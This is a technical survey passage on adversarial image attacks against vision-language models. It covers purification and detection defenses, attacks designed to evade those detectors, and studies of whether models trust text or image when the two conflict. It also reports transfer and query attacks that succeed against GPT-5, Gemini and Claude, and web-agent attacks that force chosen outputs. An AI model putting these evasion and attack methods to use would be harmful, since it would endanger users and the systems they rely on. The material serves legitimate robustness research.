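*Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) guides the restoration with BLIP's caption of the altered image. In one example, the attack fools a classifier, but BLIP's caption still includes the word "truck", which steers the restoration towards the correct object. This works because the attack targeted a different model. If it had also fooled BLIP, the caption would have steered the restoration towards the false content. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) avoids captions for this reason and uses the image's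 outlines instead, although those also come from pixels the attacker has altered.

*CoDefend* (2025), a defense for multimodal models, guides the cleaning with an editing instruction and adds a defensive prompt. The instruction doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker can't corrupt it through the pixels. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nobody had published an attack designed to break CoDefend. The survey treats this as a gap in the research, and it isn't evidence that CoDefend would survive such an attack.

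The highest reported scores for text-guided cleaning are from *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which cleans CLIP's image vector instead of the pixels. The simpler of its two versions moves this vector towards the text vector for "a photo of a.", a prompt with the class name left out. The idea is that vectors of natural images lie closer to this text vector than those of altered images do. Against AutoAttack, the paper reports 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (previous best 71.7%) and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255 (previous best 59.6%).

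AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that was not designed around CLIPure, so these scores may overstate CLIPure's robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that scores often overstate robustness when nobody has tested a defense with strong attacks tailored to it. When discussing diffusion defenses, it adds that making gradients hard to compute does not by itself make a defense robust.

The geometry of the simpler version also gives a reason to doubt that it can repair much. Let $z$ be the corrupted image vector, $t_0$ the vector for the unfinished prompt and $t_c$ the vector for class $c$. Moving $z$ towards $t_0$ gives a mixture of the two, so the new score for each class is

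$$(a z+b t_0)\cdot t_c=a\,(z\cdot t_c)+b\,(t_0\cdot t_c)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every class. The first term is the corrupted score multiplied by a constant. The second favors some class names over others but adds no new information about what the image shows. The attacker therefore faces much the same problem as before, with the boundaries between classes shifted.

### When the detector shares an encoder with its target

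MirrorCheck depends on the second encoder interpreting the altered image correctly. The encoder failed to do this in a test on UniDiffuser, a model that can both caption and generate images. The detector and UniDiffuser used the same CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32. The average similarity between original and generated pictures was 0.750 for clean images and 0.807 for altered ones, so the altered images looked more consistent. MirrorCheck caught only 37% of the altered images and flagged 64% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

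The attack had moved the image's vector in the ViT-B/32 encoder towards that of a target picture. UniDiffuser described the target, Stable Diffusion drew it, and the drawing's vector in ViT-B/32 matched the altered image's. The other four CLIP encoders, which the attack had not targeted, each detected at least 87% of the same images. Using the same encoder for the attack and the check did not make the check fail with every image generator, since ViT-B/32 was right 89.5% of the time when ControlNet replaced Stable Diffusion.

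Response profiles always come from the encoder under attack, because the same CLIP model classifies the image and scores it against the 70 prompts. If an attacker alters a dog photograph so that its vector exactly matches that of a real truck photograph, all 70 scores will match too. Only comparing the image with slightly changed copies could then reveal the attack. Ordinary attacks are easier to detect because they often push the vector well outside the range of natural images.

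### Attacks designed to evade the check

In most of these tests, the attacker tried to fool the model but not the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that took their detector into account. The table compares the detector's ROC-AUC, in percent, under both kinds of attack. "Flow" is an attack that warps the image instead of changing its colors directly, and STL-10 is another ten-class image dataset.

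| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| CW | 99.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 84.1 |

The researchers conclude that the detector retains a substantial ability to tell altered images from clean ones, and it outperformed four detectors based on the geometry of the image vectors. But its average of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 means it would catch only about 30% of altered images at a 5% false-alarm rate, if the suspicion scores for clean and altered images follow bell curves of equal width. That assumption fits the detector's ordinary results well.

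Attacking MirrorCheck is harder because gradients can't pass through the words of a caption. To get around this, Fares and colleagues trained a small network to convert UniDiffuser's internal features directly into input for Stable Diffusion. This let them search for an image that produced the chosen caption and also matched the picture generated from it. To counter this attack, the defense picked its encoders at random and added a little noise to their weights. With seven or more encoders, it detected over 98% of the attacks, but the test used only ten pairs of images and targets.

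A second adaptive attack did better. When MirrorCheck used one encoder and the attacker knew which, its detection accuracy was 55%, or 50% with noise in the weights. With five known encoders, accuracy was 75% without noise and 85% with it. The scores are all multiples of 5%, so a single image may account for a five-point difference. Captions were less similar to the attacker's target when the attack also had to evade the detector (0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary attack). This is some evidence that an attacker can't easily produce a false caption and keep the two pictures similar, at least when several different encoders are used to compare them.

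Zhang and colleagues report no attack designed to evade PIP. An attacker with access to the model could add a loss term that keeps the attention pattern for a yes/no question close to normal. Keeping the probe question secret would make this harder. But perturbations computed with one set of questions often work with others, so an attack that evades several guessed probes might also evade the real one.

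VALD has been tested against one attack built to survive a transformation it uses, M-Attack, which is designed to survive cropping. When all the changed copies were crops, VALD scored 0.359, no better than the undefended model's 0.360. The mixture of transformations raised the score to 0.673, but M-Attack was not designed to survive the whole mixture. Other transformation defenses have held up poorly against attackers who plan for them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested AI agents on web-shop pages, such an attack cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defense was JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise. An attacker could similarly average over VALD's ten copies to look for a perturbation that produces the same false caption in most of them. The first stage might then accept the image as clean. If it didn't, the merging stage would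 probably still return the false caption, since most of the copies would agree on it.

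## Which input a model trusts when image and text disagree

A true description in the prompt can protect a model only if it influences the answer more than the altered image does. Researchers disagree about which input usually has more influence. Most of their experiments pair an ordinary image with false text, while an image-only attack may pair true text with a misleading image. The results are still relevant because the model cannot directly detect which input is false. A model that readily follows false text will probably also follow true text when an altered image contradicts it.

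### Conflicting findings

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, reported "blind faith in text" among vision-language models. They asked ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical problems and web pages. With each question, they supplied text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

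The table shows the VQA v2 results for misleading text, in percent. The last column covers cases where the model gave different answers from the image alone and the text alone, then repeated one of them when given both. It shows how often the model repeated the text's answer.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with misleading text | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |
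| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text about as often when the text was correct (86.3%) as when it was wrong. Correct text raised the model's accuracy to 92.3%, so following the text helps or harms accuracy depending on whether the text is right.

Instructions do little to change which input a model trusts. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 16.8% of the time when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Further training on 1,000 examples had a much larger effect, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text from 28.7% to 71.3% but lowering its accuracy with true text from 92.3% to 87.6%. Such training would probably also make a model easier to mislead with an altered image.

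Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, dispute that models generally favor text. They paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported the image even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards the caption on two datasets of small images but reported either input well on the other datasets.

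The InstructBLIP result casts doubt on Cui and colleagues' suggestion that the model's design lets text outweigh the image. If InstructBLIP relies more on unaltered images than on captions, a true description probably helped it so much under attack because the attack had left little usable information in the image.

Hua and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Simple classifiers could recover the image's label and the caption's label from the models' internal vectors, and tell almost perfectly whether the two matched. The vectors therefore contained the information needed to detect the conflict, but the models didn't always use it. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers found attention heads that always promote the image's answer, others that always promote the caption's, and "router heads" that promote whichever one the prompt specifies. Multiplying the output of one router head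 by ten improved the model's answers about both the image and the caption on nearly all the datasets.

Which input a model trusts also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) gave five models math problems, science problems and scene descriptions in which image and text disagreed. In one task, the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, using a drawing and a table of numbers. The models tended to follow the table when the network had few connections, but most relied entirely on the drawing when it had 32 or more. Across all tasks and models, the share of answers that followed the image minus the share that followed the text ranged from −74.4 to +56.8 percentage points.

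The order of the inputs can change which one a model trusts. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 models two false passages that supported different answers, one as text and the other as a picture of text. On one of two datasets, InternVL3-8B followed the text about 28 times as often as the picture when the picture came first, but followed the picture nearly four times as often as the text when the text came first. Eight of the 13 models changed their preference with the order on that dataset, and seven of those eight favored whichever source came last. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in Phi-3.5, which followed text more when the text came first.

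On the same dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the picture and two older LLaVA models strongly favored the text, regardless of order. The pictures contained only writing, so these results may not apply to photographs of objects and scenes.

### The cost of following the text

A developer could make a model rely more on text, but the model would then repeat more of its users' mistakes. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe more objects than an image contained, for example "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. They used only images whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly.

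When the image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but accepted the false one from the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, even when it was far too high. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident about larger counts before seeing the false number, which suggests that they rely more on the prompt when the visual evidence is weak.

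The researchers then removed the information carried by three attention heads in one model and ten in each of the other two. The share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the models still counted about as well as before when asked directly. But the researchers did not test the altered models on images changed by an attacker, where they might also ignore a true number in the prompt.

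Newer models still accept many false statements about images. *CAER* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B corrected a false premise about the image in 63% and 62% of cases, but accepted it in over 30%. InternVL3-8B accepted it in 74%. According to *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026), models often encode the correct visual answer and then switch to the text's answer in their last layers.

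### A rule that accounts for both preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, proposed that a model's choice depends on how certain it is about each input and on a built-in preference for one of them. They varied how hard each input was to interpret. The text might state that a square was blue or compare its color to a morpho butterfly's wings, and the square in the image might be easy to see or small and partly hidden. All six models tested became steadily less likely to follow the text as they became less certain about it relative to the image. The Qwen models tended to follow the image even when the text was somewhat easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

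Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this idea into a formula in October 2026. They used 2,765 questions about documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. For example, an image might show a blue sky while the passage called it gray. They measured a model's preference as

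$$s_J=\log P(a_T\mid q,t,v)-\log P(a_V\mid q,t,v)$$

where $q$ is the question, $t$ the text, $v$ the image, $a_T$ the text's answer and $a_V$ the image's answer. A positive score means the model favors the text's answer, and a negative score means it favors the image's. The formula predicts this score from three measurements and two weights:

$$s_J=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

- $\pi_0$ is the prior, the model's preference between the two answers when it receives only the question.
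- $e_T$ is the text evidence, the amount by which the preference changes when the model receives the text without the image.
- $e_V$ is the visual evidence, the change when it receives the image without the text. It is normally negative, because the image supports the other answer.
- $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights that the model gives to the two kinds of evidence. They stay the same for every question in a dataset.

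The form of the rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If the text and the image provide independent evidence about the answer, an ideal observer would add $e_T$, $e_V$ and $\pi_0$, with both weights set to one. Barua and colleagues let the weights differ from one because studies of human perception found that people give some senses more weight than an ideal observer would.

They tested the rule on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They combined six levels of image blur, from none to severe, with six levels of text corruption, in which between 0% and 100% of the words were replaced with random ones. They estimated the weights from the 11 combinations in which at most one input was degraded, then predicted each model's preferences for new questions in the other 25.

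The table compares this rule with the alternatives. Each score is an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's preferences that a rule explains, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident input | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with equal weights of one | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
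| Two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Free weights for all terms, plus a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The models evidently blend the two inputs, since predicting that they follow the more confident one works much less well. The interaction term adds almost nothing, so in these tests each input had much the same influence however strong the other was. When the researchers degraded the inputs in other ways, by blacking out parts of the image and making the text vaguer, the old weights predicted preferences about as well as newly fitted ones.

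The rule helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. On undamaged inputs, text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as visual evidence, probably because the text states the answer while the model has to work it out from the image. A model can therefore often follow the text without giving it extra weight. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images. The shift towards images on harder problems could likewise occur because complicated text provides weaker evidence, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not measure this.

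The order effects that Lee and colleagues found don't fit as easily. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the text, so their weights may not hold when the order changes. Their score also compares two given answers, while users usually let the model write its own. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, the choice agreed with the score in 75% to 82% of the cases where the order of the options didn't affect the choice.

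### A worked example

The averages for Qwen3.5 on VQA v2 show how close the balance can be. On undamaged inputs, the text evidence is 6.130 and the visual evidence is −3.012, so the text is 2.03 times as strong. The weights are 0.426 for text and 0.756 for images, a ratio of 0.563. Multiplying the two ratios gives the text an advantage of about 1.14 to 1 before the prior. The prior is −0.152, which slightly favors the image's answer:

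$$s_J=0.426\times 6.130+0.756\times(-3.012)-0.152\approx 2.61-2.28-0.15=0.18$$

A score of 0.18 corresponds to a 55% probability for the text's answer, counting only the two candidates. Suppose the text is true and the image supports an attacker's false answer. In the table, only the strength of the visual evidence changes.

| State of the image | Visual evidence | Score | Probability of the true answer |
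|---|---|---|---|
| No useful evidence left | 0 | 2.46 | 92% |
| False evidence of average strength | −3.01 | 0.18 | 55% |
| False evidence 8% stronger than average | −3.25 | 0.00 | 50% |
| False evidence as strong as the text | −6.13 | −2.17 | 10% |

Making the false visual evidence 8% stronger is enough to cancel the text's advantage. With a second set of weights, which Barua and colleagues fitted to averages instead of individual questions, the figure is about 13%. The margin is wider for Qwen3.5 on real-world scenes, where the visual evidence would have to be 86% stronger, and for Gemma3 on VQA v2, where it would have to be 59% stronger. These are averages, so the text would already lose on many individual questions.

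Under this rule, a plain question offers little protection. It provides no evidence for either answer, so $e_T$ is zero however much weight the model gives to text. In the example, with such a question, false visual evidence of average strength would give the attacker's answer a probability of about 92%.

### Weakened and falsified images

Blur weakens visual evidence by moving $e_V$ towards zero, which gives the text more influence on the answer. An adversarial perturbation also makes the original content harder to recognize, but it can supply strong evidence for something false, so it may not increase the text's influence as blur does. Barua and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, so applying their rule to attacks is an inference.

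Some attacks probably resemble blur. The method in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) makes the model as uncertain as possible about its next word. If the image no longer supports any particular answer, the model should usually follow a true sentence in the prompt. This may be why describing the correct object helped so much against Cui and colleagues' untargeted attacks.

A targeted attack is closer to the bottom row of the table. In one example from Zini and colleagues, an altered photograph of a military tank makes a model report an ambulance. A true caption then has to outweigh the image's evidence for "ambulance". That evidence can be unusually strong because the attacker isn't limited to what an ordinary photograph would provide. In the ImageBind experiments, for instance, altered images matched false labels much more closely than real images matched true ones.

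An attacker with access to the whole model may do better than the rule predicts. Such an attacker can search for a perturbation that directly lowers $s_J$ with the true text in the prompt, whereas blur and blacked-out pixels aren't designed to affect how the model combines its inputs. Early attacks on visual question answering could redirect the model's attention, so a perturbation might reduce the text's influence as well as falsify the image.

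The closest test of this with real adversarial images appears to be on web agents, systems that browse and shop on a user's behalf. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) created 200 tasks in which an attacker could alter one image on a web page, such as a product photograph, by at most 16/256. The attacker's goals included making the agent misreport a product's color or add the product to the cart. The attacks succeeded up to 67% of the time, even though the user's instruction was intact and the altered image covered less than 5% of the page.

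The success rate Wu and colleagues report doesn't show whether true text elsewhere on the page weakened the attack, or whether the weights estimated from blurred images apply to adversarial ones.

Some of these agents use a separate captioning model to convert images into text before the main model chooses an action. Wu and colleagues found that attacking the captioner alone could give an attacker control of the agent. The attacker's false claim then reaches the main model as text, so heavier reliance on text by that model would make the attack more effective.

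## How much the attacker must know: whole-model, encoder-only and transferred attacks

Whether clean text can outweigh an adversarial image depends on how strong the attack is, which in turn depends on what the attacker knew and how long they searched. Several results that favor clean text come from attackers who ignored the question put to the model or stopped searching early.

### Two kinds of attack on LLaVA

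Cui and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 kept most of its accuracy on VQA v2 under an encoder-only attack. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues ran whole-model attacks on a LLaVA-1.5 that used the ordinary CLIP encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks an untested budget.

| Attack | Model size | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only, PGD, 20 steps | 13B | 78.4 | – | – | 64.4 |
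| Encoder only, APGD, 20 steps | 13B | 78.4 | – | – | 67.4 |
| Whole model, one APGD run, 100 steps | 7B | 75.7 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| Whole model, several attacks in turn | 7B | 75.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With several attacks in turn, the whole-model attacker left almost nothing at a quarter of the encoder-only attacker's budget. One reason is that the question is part of the loss. For a LLaVA with a single projection matrix $W$, the gradient that guides the search is

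$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top} W^{\top}\,\nabla_{H_v} L(H_v,p,y)$$

where $J$ holds the rate at which each image feature changes with each pixel value. The last factor measures how the probability of the correct answer $y$ to the question $p$ would respond to each feature that the language model receives. If the user asks whether a photograph shows a sunset, this factor is large for the features the model uses to judge the light, and the attack changes those. Cui and colleagues' attacker instead used a label such as "a photo of a sheep", which gives no particular reason to disturb the evidence about the sunset.

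The studies differ in other ways too, so one can't credit the whole gap to the attacker's knowledge of the question:

- **Retries.** The staged attack that Malik and colleagues used goes back to the surviving images at higher numerical precision, so their lowest scores reflect the best of several attempts for each image. Cui and colleagues describe a single attack per image for each method.
- **Steps.** Each whole-model run took 100 steps, compared with 20 for the encoder-only attacks.
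- **Model.** The encoder-only study used the larger LLaVA.
- **Sample and scoring.** Malik and colleagues used 500 random images, which puts a margin of about four points on a score near 34%. They describe their score as the percentage of questions answered correctly, while Cui and colleagues followed the benchmark's official procedure.

The row for one APGD run helps to separate these causes. At 8/255, a single run without retries accounts for about half of the difference between 67.4% and zero. Model size probably explains little of this, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues' whole-model APGD attack also left the 13B model with 33.6%. That leaves the change of objective and the larger number of steps, which neither study varied separately.

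The single run's result hardly changes when the budget quadruples, so something other than the budget must have stopped the search. Low numerical precision is a plausible cause. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the loss is close to zero and its gradient can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. A transfer test in the same paper also lists 33.4% and 32.8% for this model on its own altered images. The caption attributes them to the full set of attacks, but those images may have come from an earlier stage.

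A score of zero is worse than guessing, so the strongest attacks must be giving the language model evidence for wrong answers, and nothing in the clean question contradicts that evidence.

Access to the whole model doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Fox and colleagues' whole-model PGD left LLaVA-1.5-13B with 90% of its clean score, more than the encoder-only attacks did. An encoder-only attack can be very damaging if it aims at more than one label, as the universal perturbation against the encoder's internal layers did. The 64% to 67% in the table therefore measures resistance to a narrow objective as well as to an attacker with limited knowledge.

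Knowing the encoder also appears to matter more than knowing the language model. When Malik and colleagues transferred adversarial images between versions of LLaVA, the results on VQA v2 followed the same pattern as those on captioning. At 8/255, images fitted to FARE lowered the ordinary CLIP version's score to 44.5%. Images fitted to ViT-G lowered it only to 70.9%, even though the attacker had used the questions.

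### How long the attacker searches

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extended whole-model attacks on captioning and question answering to systems built around large language models. They were concerned with an honest user who receives an altered image from someone else. They attacked the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, whose language model draws on image features through cross-attention, and included the prompt in the loss.

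The table shows results for 1,000 examples per dataset and 500 steps of APGD. OK-VQA asks questions that require outside knowledge.

| Task | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA (% accuracy) | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| VizWiz (% accuracy) | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong COCO images scored 3.0, and the model's captions at 4/255 scored worse. Questions gave no more protection than the caption prompt, even at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

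Schlarmann and Hein also varied the number of attack steps on 100 COCO images at 1/255. They counted the targeted attack as successful if the output contained the full chosen sentence.

| APGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12 |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83 |

Ten steps were too few to show that an attacker could make this model write a chosen sentence, but 5,000 steps succeeded 83% of the time with the same model, images and perturbation budget. Sentence length also matters. With 500 steps on the larger sample, "Please reset your password" succeeded for 52% of images at 1/255, while a longer sentence about vaccine side effects succeeded for 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 84%.

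### Why one model resisted a targeted encoder attack

It is less clear what counts as resistance in the encoder-only attacks that Zini and colleagues published in August 2026. Most of their 1,000 pairs of source and target photographs were unrelated, so an attack might have to make a model treat a photograph of a dog in a meadow as one of a bedside lamp. The table gives success rates in percent, by model and budget.

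| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 |

Zini and colleagues call Phi an outlier and suggest that its architecture deserves study, but don't establish a cause. The untargeted result makes it unlikely that Phi's encoder is generally stable. Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to each model because the encoders differ in structure and in which layers an attacker can reach. If the attack on Phi acted on features other than those its language model relies on, pushing them away from the original could still ruin the description, while pulling them towards a target might not produce a coherent new scene. The 50-step search may also have been too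 short, since the targeted attack on OpenFlamingo had barely begun to work by then.

Nor can the prompt explain the difference, because every model received the same request.

Encoder-only attacks take little enough compute to be a realistic threat. The encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, one encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the small version, so an attacker can compute gradients for its vision encoder without running the large model.

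### Transfer to GPT, Gemini and Claude

Attacks on closed commercial models often rely on transfer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) presents a transfer attack called VISTA. It alters a source image until eight open vision encoders give it features like those of a target picture. To decide where to concentrate the changes, it covers parts of the source image with gray patches and records how a model's answers change. VISTA-Proxy uses the open model Qwen3-VL for this step and does not query the commercial model before the final test. VISTA-Victim queries the commercial model itself, 121 times per image.

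The table compares the success rates (%) of both versions and two earlier transfer attacks on 100 image pairs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA-Victim | 97 | 85 | 70 |

The differences on GPT-5 and Gemini are within sampling error, but those on Claude are far outside it. Removing the step that finds sensitive regions cut VISTA-Victim's success from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. Claude's resistance to the older attacks therefore seems to have depended on where those attacks altered the image. Reasoning at length before answering gave Claude little added protection, since VISTA-Proxy still succeeded on 60% of images.

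An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target images at 0.3 or higher out of 1, which requires only a broad resemblance. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced VISTA-Victim's success rates to 45%, 40% and 11%. Three human judges agreed with the 0.3 threshold in 94% of 300 cases, so most of the successes conveyed the target's general meaning, but the descriptions often missed details. VISTA-Victim's images produced at least one of three target keywords in 78% to 91% of cases, but all three in only 13% to 22%.

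An attacker without access to the model also needs a larger perturbation. At 4/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 26% of images against GPT-5, 11% against Gemini and 1% against Claude. At 8/255, it reached 82% against GPT-5 and 46% against Gemini, but no method exceeded 5% against Claude. With full access, Schlarmann and Hein forced an exact short sentence every time at 4/255, although on an older and smaller model.

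Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested whether success depended on the prompt. They paired the same VISTA-Proxy images with four prompts: the default "Describe this image.", a request for detail about the main subject, a request for a concise description, and a question about the main visual contents. Success varied by at most three points for each model, so rewording a general request doesn't help, as expected with an attack that matches image features without fitting them to a prompt. All four prompts were requests for a description, so the test didn't measure the effect of a specific question or a true sentence about the scene.

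Zhang, Ding and colleagues did use a specific question in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (October 2025). They asked each model "Does this image contain a …?", naming the correct object, and counted a "no" as a successful attack. Every model had answered correctly on all 57 clean images. The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice VISTA's.

The transfer attack used three open CLIP models. The query attack changed random squares of the image, prompted the victim model to choose which of two versions was less likely to contain the object, and kept the changes its replies favored. It needed only the model's written replies and was limited to 1,000 queries. The figures are success rates in percent.

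| Model | Queries only | Transfer only | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | 35.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 64.9 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's vision encoder closely resembles the open CLIP models, which would explain why the transfer attack worked better on GPT than on Claude. The VISTA results fit this idea, but neither team could inspect the commercial encoders. Querying Claude Opus 4 doubled the success of the transferred images, so feedback from the target model can partly make up for what the attacker doesn't know about it.

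The question in this test named an object that was in the image, yet the models often answered that it wasn't there. This is evidence that a specific question doesn't strongly protect a model, but it is limited because asking about an object doesn't tell the model that it is present. The attacker also only had to hide one object, which is easier than making the model describe a chosen scene.

Transfer rates also depend on the details of the attack and the victim. *DarkLLM* (May 2026), a study of language-guided attacks, tested a version of M-Attack labeled with one CLIP encoder, L/14. That version succeeded on 65% of images against GPT-4o, 34% against GPT-5-mini and 42% against Gemini-3-Flash. These rates are well below those of the version with several encoders against GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, so a low transfer rate may mean only that the attacker chose poor substitutes.

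### What a fair test of the text would need

To measure what the text contributes, a researcher has to keep the model, the images and the budget the same, vary only the text, and let the attacker know each version of it. Let $A(t,a)$ be the model's accuracy when the prompt contains the added text $t$ and the attacker computed the image for a prompt containing $a$, with $\varnothing$ for no added text. If the attacker doesn't know about the addition, the measured gain has two parts:

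$$A(t,\varnothing)-A(\varnothing,\varnothing)=\big[A(t,t)-A(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big]+\big[A(t,\varnothing)-A(t,t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the protection that remains when the attacker knows the text. The second is the extra protection when the attacker doesn't know it. This second part probably accounts for nearly all of the gain from Bhagwatkar and colleagues' random characters. The gain from Cui and colleagues' object descriptions could include both parts, because their attacker didn't use the descriptions.

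In one version of their experiment, Schlarmann and Hein added four other images with correct captions or answers to the prompt. The attacker altered only the user's image but included the examples when computing the loss. On clean COCO images, the examples raised the CIDEr score from 84.0 to 94.6. Under attack at 1/255, they raised it only from 9.6 to 11.3, and accuracy on OK-VQA stayed at 1.9%. The examples gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew them, but they described other pictures and supplied no facts about the one under attack.

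Written context can contain such facts. Wang, Han and colleagues' whole-model attack on ScienceQA reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 1.1% with the text intact, so an informed attacker can evidently overcome much of the help that text provides. Measuring the text's contribution would require a matched attack on the same questions without the context.

The attack must also be strong enough in every condition. The researcher should add steps until the score stops falling, attack all the accepted answers, and check that a larger budget never raises the score. Testing a string of uninformative text, with a new attack computed for it, would show whether the content of a true sentence matters or only its presence in the prompt.

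## Whether a model that resists the attack is using the image at all

An image-only attack can't lower the score of a model that never uses the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by training a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Perturbing an X-ray could not change the model's answers, but that is not evidence that it can read an altered X-ray.

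A model's score under attack is hard to interpret without its no-image accuracy, which is its score on the same questions with the images withheld. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) calls the difference between the scores with and without images the "multi-modal gain". An attack on the image mainly puts this gain at risk.

### Correcting an attacked score

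Let $C$ be the score on clean images, $A$ the score on attacked images and $N$ the no-image accuracy. The share of the image's contribution that survives the attack is

$$R=\frac{A-N}{C-N}$$

The numbers below are illustrative. In all three cases the attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%, so the model keeps 85% of its clean score.

| Type of question | Clean | Attacked | No image | Image's contribution | Share that survives |
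|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly answerable from the text | 80 | 68 | 65 | 15 | 3/15 = 20% |
| Partly answerable from the text | 80 | 68 | 50 | 30 | 18/30 = 60% |
| Rarely answerable from the text | 80 | 68 | 20 | 60 | 48/60 = 80% |

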